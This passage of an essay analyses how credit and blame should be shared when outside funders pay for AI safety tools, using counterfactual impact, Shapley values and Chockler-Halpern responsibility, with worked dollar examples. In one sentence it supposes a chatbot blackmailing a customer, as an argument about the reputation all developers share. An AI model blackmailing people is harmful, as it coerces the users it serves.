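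A developer's position in the race also matters, though saving $1 million changes it very little. Free tools help small developers more, relative to their size, because building a tool costs about the same for a company of any size. These tools slightly narrow the leader's advantage, which is good or bad depending on who leads.

### Why rivals leave shared work undone

A developer often won't pay for safety research when its rivals would get much of the benefit. When it won't, outside research doesn't replace any of its spending.

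Suppose a piece of research costs $1 million and would be worth $400,000 to each of four developers once it was public. Together they would gain $1.6 million, but none of them would pay $1 million to gain $400,000. If a charity pays for the research, all four developers become safer, and the charity frees none of their money because none of them was going to do the research. If the research were worth $1.5 million to each developer, any of them would pay for it, and the charity might replace up to four projects.

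Spillovers, or benefits that go to others, are a good reason to fund public work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suspects that they cause developers to do too little exploratory safety research, because ideas spread more easily than machines and exploratory research costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will work. Trout doesn't extend this to all safety research. Companies have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback extensively, because small improvements to a known method benefit their own products. The case for funding public work is stronger for new kinds of AI that are safe by design, which would need scientific breakthroughs.

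An industry's reputation can work in the same way. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies realised that a bad accident at one plant could ruin them all. They set up a body that inspects plants and reports ratings to their owners, and the industry's own insurer requires its customers to join. AI developers may be in a similar position. A disaster at one developer could turn the public against all of them, so a developer that prevents one also protects its rivals, even if they did nothing to help. Each therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others.

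That could at least make developers willing to share safety research once they have done it. According to one informal argument, if a chatbot blackmails a customer, the customer may stop using chatbots altogether, so every developer wants its rivals' models to behave safely. A critic replied that much safety research helps models judge which requests to refuse, and customers can easily compare models on that. A developer would have good reason to keep such research to itself.

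Trout suggests that governments could require developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research, and all the developers would share the cost. Each of the four developers would pay $250,000 for the research worth $400,000 to it, so all would benefit. Together they would pay $1 million that they wouldn't have to pay if a charity funded the research. But Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to existing products, so charities and governments would still have to pay for that work. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company didn't fund the research behind the proposal.

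### Dividing the $4 million

In the earlier example, four developers would each have spent $1 million building the same tool. Instead, one researcher built it with one funder's money, and neither could have done so without the other. Each developer then chose to use the tool and cancel its own project. How much of the $4 million did the researcher, the funder and each developer free?

Under the counterfactual rule, a party's share is the amount that would be lost without it. The tool would not exist without the researcher or without the funder, so each of them has a share of $4 million. Without any one developer, the total would be $1 million lower, so each developer's share is $1 million. The shares add up to $12 million, three times what the developers saved.

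The Shapley value avoids this. It adds the parties one at a time, records how much the total rises as each one joins, and averages each party's increases over every possible order. One developer's $1 million depends on the researcher, the funder and that developer, so it is added to the total only when the last of the three joins. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. The researcher and the funder each get a third of a million for each of the four developers, or $1.33 million in total.

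The shares change if a second funder would have paid for the tool had the first declined. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Party | Counterfactual, one funder | Shapley, one funder | Counterfactual, second funder ready | Shapley, second funder ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.67 |
| First funder | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second funder | – | – | 0 | 0.33 |
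| Each developer | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The first funder's counterfactual share falls from 100% to zero, even though its actions are the same. Its Shapley share also falls, because money is now easier to find than a researcher who can do the work.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value partly because its shares always add up to the total and it gives interchangeable parties equal shares. For example, Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference to whether the world got it. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

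The rule's answer depends, awkwardly, on who counts as a separate party. Suppose the funder is a donor and a grantmaker, and the tool needed both. Each developer's $1 million now depends on four parties, so the researcher's share falls from $1.33 million to $1 million, while the donor and the grantmaker together get $2 million. Sempere shows this with an invented vaccination campaign in India. A charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all needed. Merging the four developers into one company would leave the researcher's share unchanged, because the developers' savings don't depend on one another.

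Both kinds of share apply to benefits as well as harms. Anyone who holds the researcher responsible for a third of the money freed at developer A should also credit her with a third of the safety gained at developer C. If a tool does more good than harm overall, and the researcher and funder were both needed for all of its effects, neither kind of share makes the project count as harmful for either of them.

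### Choosing what to do

A researcher deciding whether to build the tool needs to compare what will happen if she builds it with what will happen if she doesn't, and the counterfactual rule makes that comparison.

The rule can still be used this way even though the total comes to $12 million. The same $4 million of savings would disappear if either the researcher quit or the funder pulled out, so adding the two losses together counts them twice. Charities make this mistake when one runs an event, a guest there signs another's giving pledge, and both charities report all the resulting donations as their own.

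Sempere's better objection is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can choose badly as a group. For example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either fund one joint project, which needs both donations and does 15 units of good, or fund separate projects that do 10 units each. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so both may choose the joint project, although the separate projects do 20 units of good in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

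But Alice and Bob could also solve the problem by talking. If they compare the result of both choosing the joint project with the result of both choosing separate ones, ordinary counterfactual reasoning gives them the right answer. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate about Shapley values, one side complained that donors who say they saved a life for $5,000 forget everyone else who made the donation work. A commenter answered that if $5,000 is the wrong number for comparing charities, people should model the counterfactuals better. On this view, Shapley values are useful mainly for assigning credit afterwards and judging people's track records.

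Dividing credit into shares can also lead people to make the wrong choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Four people can together raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place. If you count your share of the joint rescue as 25 lives, you will stay, and the ten will die even though the miners would have been saved without you.

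Parfit was criticizing equal shares, but using the Shapley value leads to the same choice here. Five people are available and any four are enough, so each person's share is 20 lives, which is still more than ten. Sempere ends by asking for a case in which the Shapley value gives a clearly senseless answer and the counterfactual rule gives a sensible one. This looks like such a case, at least if each person only compares the shares.

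The fifth-rescuer problem also arises in AI safety research. For example, a nonprofit might have to choose between building a monitor that a developer would otherwise build itself and doing theoretical work that nobody else would do. The monitor is worth $1 million of safety and the theory $400,000. This example ignores what the developer does with its savings. Either party could have supplied the monitor, so the nonprofit's Shapley share is half its value, or $500,000, while its share of the theory is the full $400,000. If the nonprofit chooses by Shapley share, it builds the monitor, and the total is $1 million of safety instead of $1.4 million. Under the counterfactual rule, the monitor counts for zero, so the nonprofit chooses the theory.

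Sempere gives an informal proof that if everyone maximises Shapley value per dollar, they will get the best total result. Even if the proof is right, developers don't choose their projects that way, and a funder has to take their behaviour as given. A rule that gives the funder half the credit for work a company was about to do anyway hides the fact that the funding replaced the company's own spending.

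The funder with a willing replacement is in much the same position as the rescuer. If it withdraws to avoid freeing $4 million for racing, the second funder pays for the work and the developers save the money anyway. Withdrawing still affects what else gets funded, because the first funder can now spend its money on something else and the second can't. The first funder should compare what each of them would do with the money, which the table of shares doesn't show.

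### Paying for harm and blaming people for it

Sometimes people do need shares that add up to the total. Suppose the six parties agree to make up for the harm by paying for safety research that nobody else would do. If a fifth of the $4 million goes to capabilities, and safety work again does 10 times as much good per dollar, $80,000 of research would cancel the harm. The six would pay $240,000 in total under counterfactual shares but only $80,000 under Shapley shares, of which the researcher would owe about $27,000. Both totals are small for a tool with four large users.

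Unlike shares of a bill, shares of blame don't have to add up to the whole. If two people push a car off a cliff and neither could have done it alone, each can be fully to blame.

Under the counterfactual rule, people also escape blame too easily. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and a single copy would have done all the damage. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would have caused the same damage, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage. Parfit considered two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference alone, but Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

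However, the Shapley value spreads blame to people who did nothing. In the $4 million example, the second funder gets the same share as the first, although it never paid for anything. In a case with one job and three equally good applicants, Sempere gives the employer 75% of the value of the work and each applicant about 8%, including the two who weren't hired. That is a sensible way to measure how scarce applicants are, but it would be an odd way to decide whom to blame for what the new employee does.

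The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that fits blame better. A person's degree of responsibility is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of other facts that would have had to be different before that person's act decided the outcome. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

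In the $4 million example, the researcher and the first funder each have a degree of responsibility of 1. This holds even if a second funder was ready to pay, because the second funder paid nothing, and with that held fixed, the result depended on the first funder's money. The second funder has a degree of 0. If both had paid in full when one payment was enough, each would have a degree of 1/2. A developer has a degree of 1 for its own $1 million. When all four developers raced with their savings, each has a degree of 1/4 for the fact that at least one did, because the other three would have had to hold back before its choice mattered.

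These numbers don't add up to a particular total and aren't meant to, and they don't measure how much harm was done. A very small effect still counts in proportion to its size. A developer could truthfully say that $1 million pays for about ten minutes of OpenAI's computing in 2026, but Parfit considered it a mistake to conclude from this kind of fact that one's own part doesn't matter. In his example, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to many thirsty people in a desert. No drinker will notice any one pint, but together the pints relieve a great deal of thirst. In this case the total is small too, which is a better reason not to worry much than the small size of each developer's part.

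### Does the developer's choice excuse the researcher?

If a researcher's work saves a developer $1 million and the developer spends the money on racing its competitors, the researcher seems to have a good excuse, because she gave away a safety tool and had no say in the company's budget.

Courts often accept excuses like this. When somebody freely and deliberately does harm, the law may treat their act as breaking the chain of causation between the harm and whoever made it possible. The Shapley value makes no such distinction. It treats a developer's decision to race as another necessary contribution, like the funder's money, and divides the result equally. If the calculation treated the developers as background conditions instead of a party, the researcher's and the funder's shares would be $2 million each.

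The excuse doesn't change what the researcher should do beforehand. If she expects the developer to use its savings to race, she should count that as an effect of publishing, whoever is to blame for it. A doctor who knows that a patient will misuse a drug has to consider that before prescribing it, even though the patient would be the one misusing it.

It has more force once the harm is done, but less if she saw the harm coming. Someone who lends car keys to a drunk friend can't put all the blame on the friend. Yet we don't blame the inventor of a better seat belt when some drivers go faster because of it, even if the inventor expected a few of them to. Unlike the keys, the seat belt protects people, and its inventor wasn't passing up a better way to protect them. A safety tool is more like the seat belt if it does more good than harm overall. It becomes more like the keys if its maker knows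 that it will add nothing to safety, will free up money for the AI race, and takes time she could have spent on something useful.

Chockler and Halpern account for foresight by separating blame from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she could expect to have, given what she believed before she acted. If the researcher thought there was a 20% chance that developers would use the savings to race, her blame for the racing is 0.2, even though her responsibility turned out to be 1. They also allow blame to be based on what a person ought to have believed, so that a funder can't avoid it by never asking what developers would have built.

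The parties differ a good deal in what they could have known. A researcher may know her subject well but have no idea what four companies plan to build next year. A funder compares many projects and can ask developers about their plans before it pays, so it has less excuse for funding something that several of them were about to finish. Each developer knows its budget, decides where the savings go and keeps the profit. Most of the blame for racing should therefore fall on the developers, with some on a funder that ignored clear signs and usually little on the researcher. The funder is mainly to blame, however, for wasting a donation on work that companies would have done anyway.

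Before paying for a tool, a funder could also ask developers to promise to keep any savings in their safety budgets. This promise would be hard to check without records of the projects the developers cancelled. But if a developer refused, the funder could hardly claim later that it hadn't expected the savings to be spent elsewhere.
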